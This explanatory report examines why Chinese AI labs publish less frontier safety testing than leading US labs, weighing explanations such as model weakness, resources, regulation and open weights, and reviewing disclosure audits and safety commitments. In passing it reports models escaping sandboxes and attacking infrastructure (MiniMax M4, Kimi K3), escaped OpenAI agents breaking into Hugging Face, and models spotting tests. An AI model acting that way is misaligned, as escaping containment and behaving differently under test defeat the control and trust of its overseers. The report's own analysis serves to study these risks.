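# Why Chinese AI labs may do less safety work than leading US labs, and whether weaker models explain it

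## What counts as safety practice, and which labs are being compared

Safety practice is the work of finding out what harm an AI model could do and preventing it. The companies compared here build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before release and publish much of what they find. The leading Chinese developers publish less and, by many accounts, protect their models less well. A popular explanation is that their models are weaker and so need less of this work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines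 many benchmarks, while the best American model scored 65.

Nobody can test that explanation without first settling which companies it is about and what "safety" covers.

### The developers

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so people can use it only through the developer's app or its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the top American ones are closed.

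The nine Chinese developers considered here are five start-ups and four large technology companies. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of Chinese open models, says that start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are short of computing power and other resources, and so tend to focus on a single flagship model. Alibaba can draw on its own cloud business to maintain a family of models in different sizes.

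The start-ups, with their main models as of early December 2026:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its main model is V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released in September to stand in for the larger V4-Pro until a V4.1-Pro is ready; the DeepSeek release log adds an update on 17 October. The weights are free to download under the MIT licence, which puts almost no limits on use, as Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported.
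- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its current one is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October with about 3 trillion parameters (another word for weights).
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University. It released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while a much larger GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.
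- MiniMax, in Shanghai, has had a stock market listing in Hong Kong since January 2026, though Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* still calls it a start-up. It launched M4 on 3 December.
- StepFun is the least known of the five abroad. Its Step-5-Preview appears in the November table of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark ranking, which HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) relayed.

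The large technology companies:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Its newest top model, Qwen4-Max Preview, comes only with a monthly subscription, and the company has announced no plan to release the weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. It did release the weights of a much smaller sibling, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, launched Hy4 in November and has promised its weights.
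- ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Its entry in the SuperCLUE table is Doubao Seed-2.1-Pro.
- Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models. Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview was its entry for mid-November in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings on Arena, a website where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Going by the name, it is a light version and not a flagship.

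The comparison group has six companies. People who speak of a safety gap usually have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Meta, which makes the Muse models, have the funding of very large companies. xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer and, like most of the Chinese labs, releases open weights. Mistral Large 3 is one of only two non-Chinese models in a list of 25 top open models from December 2025 that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. Arena's rankings for the third week of November, as IT之家 summarised them, included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Meta's Muse Wonder.

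Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral serve as controls. If xAI does no more safety work than DeepSeek, neither being Chinese nor lacking money can be the whole explanation. Comparing Chinese labs with Mistral helps show whether a practice that seems specific to Chinese labs is actually common among companies that release their model weights.

### Frontier safety and content safety

Frontier safety is work on severe risks from the most capable models. The risks are that a model helps someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or that humans lose control of a system, meaning that it acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. These terms are used internationally. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes its focus from the declaration that governments issued after the 2023 summit at Bletchley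 Park. That declaration named misuse, control and cybersecurity as risks at the frontier. The report's advisory panel included a nominee from China.

Chinese rules on generative AI focus mainly on content safety, which means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits. In China, a request for a satirical poem about Xi Jinping raises a question of content safety, while a request for help altering a virus so that it spreads more easily between people raises one of frontier safety. Some requests raise both, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, which are illegal content as well as dangerous. The two kinds of work require different skills, and a filter that catches political jokes may miss dangerous questions about virology. A company could employ hundreds of people on content safety without any of them ever testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

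The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) also makes the comparison harder, because it means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for threats that English speakers would put in separate categories. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, published an article on the dangers of AI. According to the summary in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, he warned of threats to political and ideological security from "hostile forces", deepfakes that spread political rumours, data leaks, and models such as Claude and GPT that make it easier to find software vulnerabilities and turn them into weapons. Only the last is plainly a frontier safety concern. When a Chinese company says its model has passed *anquan* testing, a translator may fairly write "safety testing", but the reader still won't know whether the tests covered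 cyberattacks or politically sensitive content. A company could therefore do a lot of *anquan* work but hardly any work on frontier safety.

### Tests, safeguards and frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, even if it would refuse to do it. Testers set tasks that stand in for the harmful one, such as breaking into a program with a known flaw. They try to keep refusals from lowering the model's score, and they compare that score with those of human experts or other models.

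Before launching Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice environments. It then tested how well the model could find and exploit software weaknesses in a controlled setting. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81%, while a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%. The test is Moonshot's own, and no independent tester has confirmed the result. If the result is accurate, the model lost some of its ability to attack software but kept most of it.

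A low score is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it looks, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

A safeguard is a measure to prevent misuse of a capable model. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks harmful ones. Account monitoring looks for customers whose requests form a suspicious pattern, so that the company can cut them off. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, often by wrapping the request in a story or role-play. The more effort a jailbreak takes, the stronger the safeguards are. This effort is a poor measure of danger unless the model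 also has the dangerous capability, because a model with no knowledge of virology, for example, would give bad advice on viruses even when jailbroken.

Moonshot's removal of cyber data is a borderline case under this definition because it makes the model less capable, whereas a safeguard in the strict sense restrains a capable model. Both have the same aim.

Some developers publish a frontier safety framework, a plan that says which capabilities trigger which tests and protections. For example, if testing shows that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, or cannot rule it out, the company must have certain protections in place before release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies were in that position in 2025 and released new models with additional safeguards. They count 12 companies that published or updated a framework that year. Most of these commitments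 are voluntary, and a company can publish a framework and ignore it, or run careful tests without having written one.

### A model and a service

The same name often refers to both a model and a service. The model is the set of weights. The service is the model as the provider offers it to users, in an app or through an API, with the provider's filters and monitoring. Kimi K3.1 Pro began as a service. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October that it was available in the company's apps and API, and promised the full weights by 4 November. While only the service existed, every request passed through Moonshot's servers, where the company could block an answer or close an account. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware without sending requests to Moonshot.

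Filters and monitoring therefore no longer apply once someone downloads the model. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the new owner can remove it with some further training. Adding a capability that the developer never trained in is harder, which is the appeal of Moonshot's method, although a determined user with the right data could try.

MiniMax sells M4 as a service, and ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) noted at the launch that there was no downloadable version yet. The company hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

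Safety test results depend partly on whether the testers used a bare model or a model with filters. If they compare Claude through Anthropic's API, which adds filters, with a DeepSeek model that they run themselves without any, the filters account for part of the difference. The comparison is still a fair test of what a malicious user could get hold of, because that user would pick the bare model too, but it is an unfair measure of how well each company trains its models to refuse.

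### Four meanings of "less safety-focused"

People who call a lab less safety-focused may mean that it runs fewer tests, publishes fewer results, has weaker safeguards, or does less safety research. A lab can be behind on one of these and not on another.

The number of tests a lab runs is the hardest thing to know from outside. When MiniMax launched M4, it disclosed that during development the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, chained several of them together, escaped from its sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. According to Mediasat, MiniMax then reduced some of the cyber capabilities in the public version. If the company had not disclosed this, an auditor working from published documents could not have distinguished it from a company that never tested. Evidence about tests has to come from staff,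 budgets, insiders or the companies' own admissions, and all of it is patchy.

Safety publications are easy to count, but the counts can mislead. DeepSeek released a technical report two days after it launched its R1 model in January 2025, and a later, peer-reviewed report on the same model included 12 pages on safety, as Meinhardt and colleagues record. A count made between the two reports would have missed those pages. Readers also cannot tell from a count whether DeepSeek ran the tests before the launch or afterwards, with the reviewers in mind. Chinese labs differ from one another, too. Moonshot's summer 2025 report on Kimi K2 had a section on safety evaluations, while the Stanford survey mentions only benchmark results for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

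Outside testers can measure the strength of a model's safeguards without the company's cooperation by sending harmful requests, trying jailbreaks and counting how often they succeed. The results show how well the safeguards work, but not why. A lab might have weak safeguards because it does not care about safety, because it lacks the staff, or because it has judged its model too weak to need strong ones.

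Safety research develops methods for making a model's refusals hard to bypass, interpreting its internal workings, and detecting when it is deceiving its testers. Papers are the natural evidence of this research, but they can make a lab's safety practice look stronger or weaker than it is. A large company may publish many papers from a research department that never works on its flagship model. A start-up with no safety papers may still apply methods that others have published.

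Moonshot's handling of K3.1 Pro rates differently on nearly every measure of safety practice. The company tested the model for dangerous capabilities, disclosed the result, and accepted some loss of performance to make the model less useful for attacks. It also promised to release the weights within two weeks of launch, after which its own filters and account checks could not restrict people using those weights.

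## The competing explanations and what each predicts

People have proposed at least seven explanations for why Chinese labs do less frontier safety work. The most common, the capability explanation, is that their models are not yet powerful enough to need more. This can mean that Chinese models cannot do severe harm, that they add little to what American labs have already released, or that Chinese developers cannot perceive dangers their models do not yet pose. Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the other two.

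### Models too weak to do severe harm

Some researchers at top Chinese labs hold this view. In Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, they say they still trail American labs by months or more, and some see an existential threat as a distant concern. Outside evaluations support the claim that they trail. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. But this explanation depends on how capable the models are in absolute terms, which a ranking doesn't show. A model six months behind the best may still be good enough to help someone break into a hospital's network.

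The claim may also hold for one danger but not another. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese companies, with limited computing power and slower progress, think it will be a long time before AI systems improve themselves fast enough to escape human control. But Chan also writes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have models nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and that terrorists could potentially use them for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons. On that view, the labs have some reason to be relaxed about loss of control but much less about misuse.

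A lab's own statements may also contradict the claim that its models are too weak to help an attacker. According to Mint, Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had matched Mythos, the Anthropic system that finds security flaws automatically and whose release had alarmed Beijing.

Chinese labs' lack of concern may rest partly on a forecast rather than on any measurement. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports an impression that Chinese companies have begun to take artificial general intelligence (systems about as capable as people at most things) seriously, but not yet superintelligence, which would far exceed people's abilities.

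### The 45-degree line

The best-known Chinese account of how safety should relate to capability comes from Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. He proposed a "45-degree line" in a 2024 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou co-wrote, sets out the idea in more detail. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, a developer whose safety improves as fast as its capability moves along a line at 45 degrees. Zhou and his co-authors allow some deviation, but they think AI development as a whole has fallen far below the line.

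The "red lines" are in the lower right of the graph, where capability far exceeds safety. They cover AI systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. An earlier "yellow line" serves as a warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses the yellow line, after which its developer must apply more rigorous checks and protections.

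This lets outsiders test the claim that weak models explain the lack of safety work. If a lab does little because its models are weak, its safety work should grow as they improve, and sharply when one of them crosses the yellow line. If the models get much better while the testing stays the same, weakness was not the reason. The 45-degree line also implies a minimum amount of testing, because nobody can tell which side of the yellow line a model is on without testing it for dangerous capabilities. Even a lab that feels sure its models are weak has to run some of those tests.

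Neither axis has units, so a company could count a better filter for political content as progress in safety and claim to be on the line. Yang and colleagues accept that researchers still have to agree on the thresholds. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Zhou with supporting some of the best safety research in China, but finds that the Yang paper's technical roadmap mentions areas of research without giving a detailed plan. Zhou's laboratory is not one of the nine developers compared here, and they are under no obligation to follow his line.

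### The follower argument

The follower argument is that releasing a potentially dangerous model should make little difference if American companies released equally capable models months ago and nothing terrible happened.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, encountered something like this attitude during two weeks in China in July 2026. In the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, he compares Chinese start-ups with Meta when it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3. As Labenz reconstructs Meta's thinking, the company was about a year behind OpenAI and Anthropic. By the time it had a model as good as GPT-4, the public had been using GPT-4 for a year and people had found ways around its refusals. Anyone who wanted to do something terrible with a model of that quality had already had the chance, so Meta could publish its own model's weights without adding much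 risk. Labenz thinks this reasoning has proved right so far, and that some Chinese start-ups share it. He doesn't name anyone he met, so this is his reading of the labs' thinking, and no company has publicly confirmed it.

Thompson (2026) quotes a related explanation in *How China Thinks About AI*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on security and alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend). Borrowing methods is a sensible way to save money, but a lab still has to apply them to its own model and check that they worked.

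The comparison with Llama is weaker evidence than it first seems, because Meta had a safety policy and tested its models. Labenz, who briefly helped probe one of them, points this out himself. Being a follower may explain why Meta released its model weights, but it does not explain why a lab would skip safety tests.

The argument also depends on how the American company released the earlier model. Suppose the model was good at hacking, so the company offered it only through its own service, with filters, and gave the unfiltered version only to security firms it had vetted. A year without a disaster would then show only that the model was safe under those conditions. An equally capable open-weight model would remove them, because anyone with enough hardware could use its hacking ability without filters.

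Defenders have already done something similar. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to NDTV's *Explained*, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the job. An attacker could switch to a Chinese model for the same reason.

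The follower argument is stronger where the American model's safeguards are weak. If a determined user can jailbreak that model anyway, the restrictions kept few people out and the Chinese copy adds little. But a company that discovers a jailbreak can close the account and repair the filter, and it can do neither once the model is running on someone else's machine. The argument also gets weaker as Chinese labs catch up. A lab that is a year behind can rely on a year of other people's experience, while a lab that is three months behind has only three months of it, and a lab that has caught up has none.

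### Dangers that developers cannot yet perceive

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a different version of the capability explanation on 17 September 2026. He was speaking to reporters at the company's annual conference in Shanghai, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. Xu said the leading American developers have "massive computing power" and "maybe only they themselves know where they are" with their models. He suggested that "the type of risk from AI that they can feel, they can perceive" might be one that developers in China cannot, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. He concluded that Chinese developers might have to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He also said that China had to balance developing AI against managing its risks.

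Xu hedged nearly every step with "maybe" or "I think", but not every report kept the hedges. Stan (2026) points out in *‘Speed up their pace’* that in the New York Post's version, Chinese researchers "must" go faster.

Huawei stands to gain from Xu's advice. It is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training advanced models, largely because US export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country. Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet Chinese demand, so it hardly needs more customers this year, but it still benefits if demand stays high. His advice also fits a wider complaint in China. Hall, Che and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers and state media see a slowdown at the frontier as a way to preserve the American lead. Xu may still be right, but this is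 a reason to look closely at his argument.

Others with no financial interest in selling chips also accept his premise. In the same week, Zilan Qian, then a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs" because American labs are progressing faster. She also said, as Mint reported, that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's impact on society. This cultural difference is a separate explanation, which would hold even if Chinese and American models were equally strong.

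Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, rejects Xu's conclusion. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, she argues that both countries would be wrong to speed up and that Chinese systems already behave in worrying ways. She cites a finding by the US-based Frontier Security that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. NDTV reports that K3 also got around a UK AI Security Institute sandbox in August, a month before Xu spoke. Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

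The K3 findings count heavily against using Xu's claim as a reason not to test, because people discovered the problems by testing. A lab that doesn't test because it perceives no danger can miss dangers that testing would reveal. A lab can also learn what stronger models do without having one. OpenAI said in the week of Xu's remarks that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and Chinese developers can read those reports.

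Xu's claim is more plausible as an account of how people come to worry. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work with unreleased models and have the computing power to run more agents for longer, which gives them more chances to see something alarming. If concern comes from such experiences, a Chinese lab should become more careful after its own first serious incident, regardless of how its models score on benchmarks.

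### Resources, rules and unpublished tests

The resource explanation is that the labs lack the money, computing power, staff or time for safety testing. It is most convincing for start-ups, because a company short of chips has to take every hour of testing out of training, and the engineers who could write a good test of hacking skill are probably also the ones it needs to improve the model. Labenz had the impression that China's large technology companies were more inclined to do safety work than the start-ups, which were racing to catch up, but he wasn't sure why. Large companies can afford the work, but they also have more to lose if they upset the government. Money alone may be a small obstacle, since Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing costs about a thousandth as much as training a top American model.

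The rules explanation is that the labs do the safety work the Chinese state requires, mostly content safety, and leave the rest to the state. Chan writes that most new public-facing models in China must pass a series of tests before release, and that the rules generally target political and social risks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system that relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Labenz's best guess is that both companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company would be overstepping if it published its own frontier safety framework.

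On this explanation, the labs are leaving part of the work of frontier safety to a powerful state rather than neglecting it. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. A company that expects the state to do this has less reason to take its own precautions. But Labenz points out that although officials can press Chinese cloud providers to drop a dangerous model, they cannot recall copies that people abroad have downloaded.

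China is drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard. If the rules explanation is right and labs mainly do what the state asks, their work on agent safety should increase when the standard takes effect, even if their models have not changed.

The disclosure explanation is that the labs test more than they publish, so the visible gap overstates the real one. Senior managers at a large Chinese technology company insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and said that an AI agent reported to them every day on the American safety debate. This gives the explanation some support, but it is evidence of interest, not of testing. Labenz also saw several Chinese chatbots start to answer a sensitive question and then delete the answer. Something besides the model was evidently checking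 the output, and a tester who examined only the weights would miss it.

Unpublished safety work can explain missing reports but not weak refusals, because outsiders can measure refusals directly. If a lab has done a lot of safety work in private, its models should be harder to misuse than its publications suggest.

### Competition, open weights and the lack of independent groups

Competition gives every lab a reason to release models sooner and leave testing until later. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast. Liu expects AI to match him at this work within a year. He writes that other companies' models would still develop if he slowed down, so he has "no choice but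 to join the cruel arms race". He was explaining why he keeps working, and did not say that DeepSeek had skipped tests. American labs are racing too, and the two leading ones do the most safety work, so competition can explain the gap only if it puts more pressure on companies that are behind.

Labs whose business model is to release open weights have less reason to build filters and monitoring, because these protect only the company's own service. Chinese developers also argue that openness improves security because defenders can inspect and adapt the models. Liu supports openness on political grounds, because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone.

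Several people told Labenz that open weights are less dangerous than Americans think. They argued that the newest models have trillions of parameters, so a disturbed person can't run one on a laptop, and that the businesses that can run them will build their own services around them. This argument addresses worries about lone individuals better than worries about a criminal group that can rent servers. The open-weights business model also explains missing filters better than missing tests, because a company that can never recall its model has more reason than others to test it before release.

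The last explanation is a lack of support from outside the labs. In the West, non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research test AI models, and Labenz credits philanthropists with keeping the American safety field alive when most people thought it eccentric. China has almost nothing comparable. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main bottleneck for Chinese AI safety as a whole is "not ideological but material". The country has 539 billionaires by Forbes' count, but its 2016 Charity Law puts charity work under Communist Party leadership, and the rules make it hard to fund independent organisations. Graduates who want to work full-time on AI risk have few jobs to apply for, and universities do much of the research instead.

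A lack of non-profits probably means that labs face fewer critics and have fewer trained people to recruit. But labs can still test their own models, and foreign groups can test open-weight models without permission from anyone in China. Concordia AI, an independent safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, also publishes comparisons in which Chinese models do poorly.

### Causes that occur together

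The usual comparison between US and Chinese labs cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict the same result. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models than DeepSeek or Moonshot, but they also have more money and more safety staff. If OpenAI tests its models more thoroughly than DeepSeek does, the difference could be due to model capability, money, Chinese rules or the lack of non-profits.

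The causes also affect one another. Money buys computing power, which helps a lab train a stronger model, which attracts customers and investors. A stronger model also causes more alarming incidents, which may persuade the company to hire more safety staff. When a Chinese start-up raises a large sum, releases a better model and publishes more safety tests within the same six months, nobody can tell from that alone whether the money or the model led to the additional tests.

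There are also very few companies to compare. Labenz thinks much of the reported gap between the two countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were left out, and those two companies may be careful for reasons of their own.

Researchers cannot randomly assign money and talent to labs, but they can look for cases where only some of the possible causes are present. Meta, Alibaba and Tencent are rich but don't have the strongest models, so they should do about as much safety work as the leaders if money is what matters, and less if capability is. In a capability-matched comparison, researchers pair a new Chinese model with an older American one of equal ability and compare the safety work each developer did at that point. A new rule applies to strong and weak labs on the same day, which helps researchers separate the effect of regulation from that of capability.

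Several explanations may be true at once. A lab that is short of staff will probably drop the tests it thinks its models need least, so staff shortages and weak models could each increase the other's effect on safety work. The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main cause.

| Explanation | When models improve | When money arrives | When a rule changes | Rich developers that are behind |
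|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models cannot do severe harm | More tests and safeguards, with a jump near dangerous levels | No change unless the money buys stronger models | The required minimum | Little frontier safety work, in any country |
| Follower argument | Little change while others release first; more once the lab leads or copies a restricted model | No change unless it buys a lead | The required minimum | Little work, and a readiness to publish weights |
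| Labs cannot perceive the risk | More work after a serious incident of their own | More work later, if stronger models bring surprises | Required tests reveal risks and prompt further work | Little work until something goes wrong |
| Resources | No change, or less testing if training takes up the chips | More tests and more safety staff | Slow or thin compliance at poor labs | About as much work as the leaders |
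| Rules | No change until the state asks | No change | Quick change, limited to what the rule covers | Chinese companies do what the state requires, however rich they are |
| Disclosure | More testing, much of it out of sight | Little visible change | A duty to publish quickly brings out existing results | Stronger safeguards than their publications suggest |
| Competition | More work once a lab has a secure lead | Little change if rivals raise money too | More work by everyone, if the rule binds all rivals | Corners cut in order to catch up |
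| Open-weight business model | Safeguards stay weak unless the lab closes its best models | Change only if the lab can afford to stop giving models away | Depends on whether the rule covers weights or only services | Weaker safeguards at open developers than at closed ones |
| No independent non-profits | Little change at home; more attention from foreign testers | Change only if the money reaches independent groups | More outside testing if charity law loosens | More work where such groups can apply pressure |

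## What the labs publish: audits of model releases and commitments

The largest count of what Chinese developers publish about safety comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models that the nine Chinese companies compared here released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results available by launch.

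Publication is clearly rare, but the measured rate depends a good deal on what SemiAnalysis counted as a separate model and what it accepted as a published result.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers collected 741 models made for products and 116 made for research. They recorded each model's release date, licence and whether people could download its weights. They then searched model cards (short documents describing a model), launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

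SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and gave a figure or a substantive conclusion. The result could be about harmful or toxic output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis gave no credit for general statements that a company had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it. The middle two rows of this table are differences between the reported totals.

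| What the researchers found for a model | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific safety result, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A specific safety result, but only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no specific result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Under this definition of a result, a test of whether a chatbot produces insults counts the same as a test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The results for some of the 31 models may therefore have nothing to do with frontier safety, and the number of models with published dangerous-capability evaluations is at most 31.

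The method is strict in another respect, because SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. Suppose a company releases one model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough safety report on the largest. It gets credit for one model out of eight, or 12.5%, although readers can learn a lot about the whole family from that report. If it releases a version for programmers a month later without a new report, its score falls to 11%.

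It makes sense to be strict about refusals, because a small model may refuse less reliably than a large one from the same family, and further training for a special purpose can weaken refusals. There is less reason to be strict about dangerous capabilities, because the smaller models in a family are generally weaker than the biggest. If the biggest can't help with a cyberattack, the smaller ones probably can't either. The percentage therefore understates what readers can learn about capabilities more than it understates what they can learn about safeguards.

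Strict counting also affects some companies more than others. Alibaba has a large family of models, so it would need to publish many more reports than DeepSeek to reach the same percentage. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies differ in how they name versions and sizes.

The total covers 2021 to 2026, starting almost two years before ChatGPT came out, when few developers anywhere published safety tests of this kind. Because it combines all those years, it can't show whether Chinese companies became more open as their models improved, which we need to know to judge the capability explanation.

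The biggest limitation of the 3.6% figure is that SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent for American developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches. If somebody counted every small version and research model that Google has released since 2021, the share with its own safety result would surely be well below 100%. It would probably still be higher than 3.6%, but nobody has published the number.

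SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding doesn't depend on how many models a company releases, or on whether old models and minor versions are counted, because one good report on one flagship model would have disproved it. It concerns frontier safety specifically, so tests for political content would not have counted.

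This is better evidence of a gap than the 3.6%, although it counts partial testing the same as no testing. A company that had tested thoroughly for cyber and biological risks, but not for loss of control, would fail. Moonshot published a cyber test of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, after the period SemiAnalysis covered. Had it come earlier, it would have added one model to the 31 under the audit's rules, but a cyber result alone would not have met the three-part standard.

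### Counting companies instead of models

Concordia AI's report on the state of AI safety in China in 2025 covered 13 leading developers from May 2024 to June 2025. Nine of them had published technical reports, and three of those had published specific safety results, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. None had published results on severe risks such as chemical and biological misuse or loss of control.

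Three of 13 companies is 23%, more than six times the SemiAnalysis percentage. The two findings are compatible because a company needs only one published test to count as publishing. The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis audit released an average of about 95 models each. If each company had published results for just three models, the total would be 27 models, or 3.2%, but every company would have published something. If one company had published all 31 results, the share of models would still be 3.6%, but only one company in nine would have published anything.

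The share of models (3.6%) is almost no guide to how many Chinese companies publish safety results, and the share of companies (three in 13) is almost no guide to how regularly they do it. People who want to make Chinese labs look careless will tend to quote the first figure, and those who want to defend them will tend to quote the second. The share of flagship models that had dangerous-capability results on launch day would be more useful, but neither study reported it.

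Both counts, however, found gaps in testing for severe risks. By mid-2025 Concordia had found no results on chemical or biological misuse or on loss of control, and in September 2026 SemiAnalysis still found no frontier text model with a full set of tests. Companies may have made some progress between the two counts, for example by publishing cyber results. But the two groups looked at different companies and used different standards, so their totals don't establish a trend.

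### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

Chinese companies have also promised to be more open. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These ask a company to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and to plan what it will do if a model reaches them, which is the substance of a frontier safety framework. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and Singer (2025) cautions in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that these companies' absence didn't necessarily mean a lack of interest.

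In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 had not made promises of this kind before, which implies that Zhipu signed both documents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, protect data, red-team their own models (attack them to find weaknesses), and be open about what their most advanced models can and can't do.

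Some of the wording in the Chinese commitments is identical to Seoul's, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired them. But the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do when a model approaches one, while the Chinese commitments cover data security and open-source models more fully. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. A company can keep the Chinese commitments without writing a frontier safety framework. At the time, Z.ai was the only Chinese company that had clearly promised what such a framework contains.

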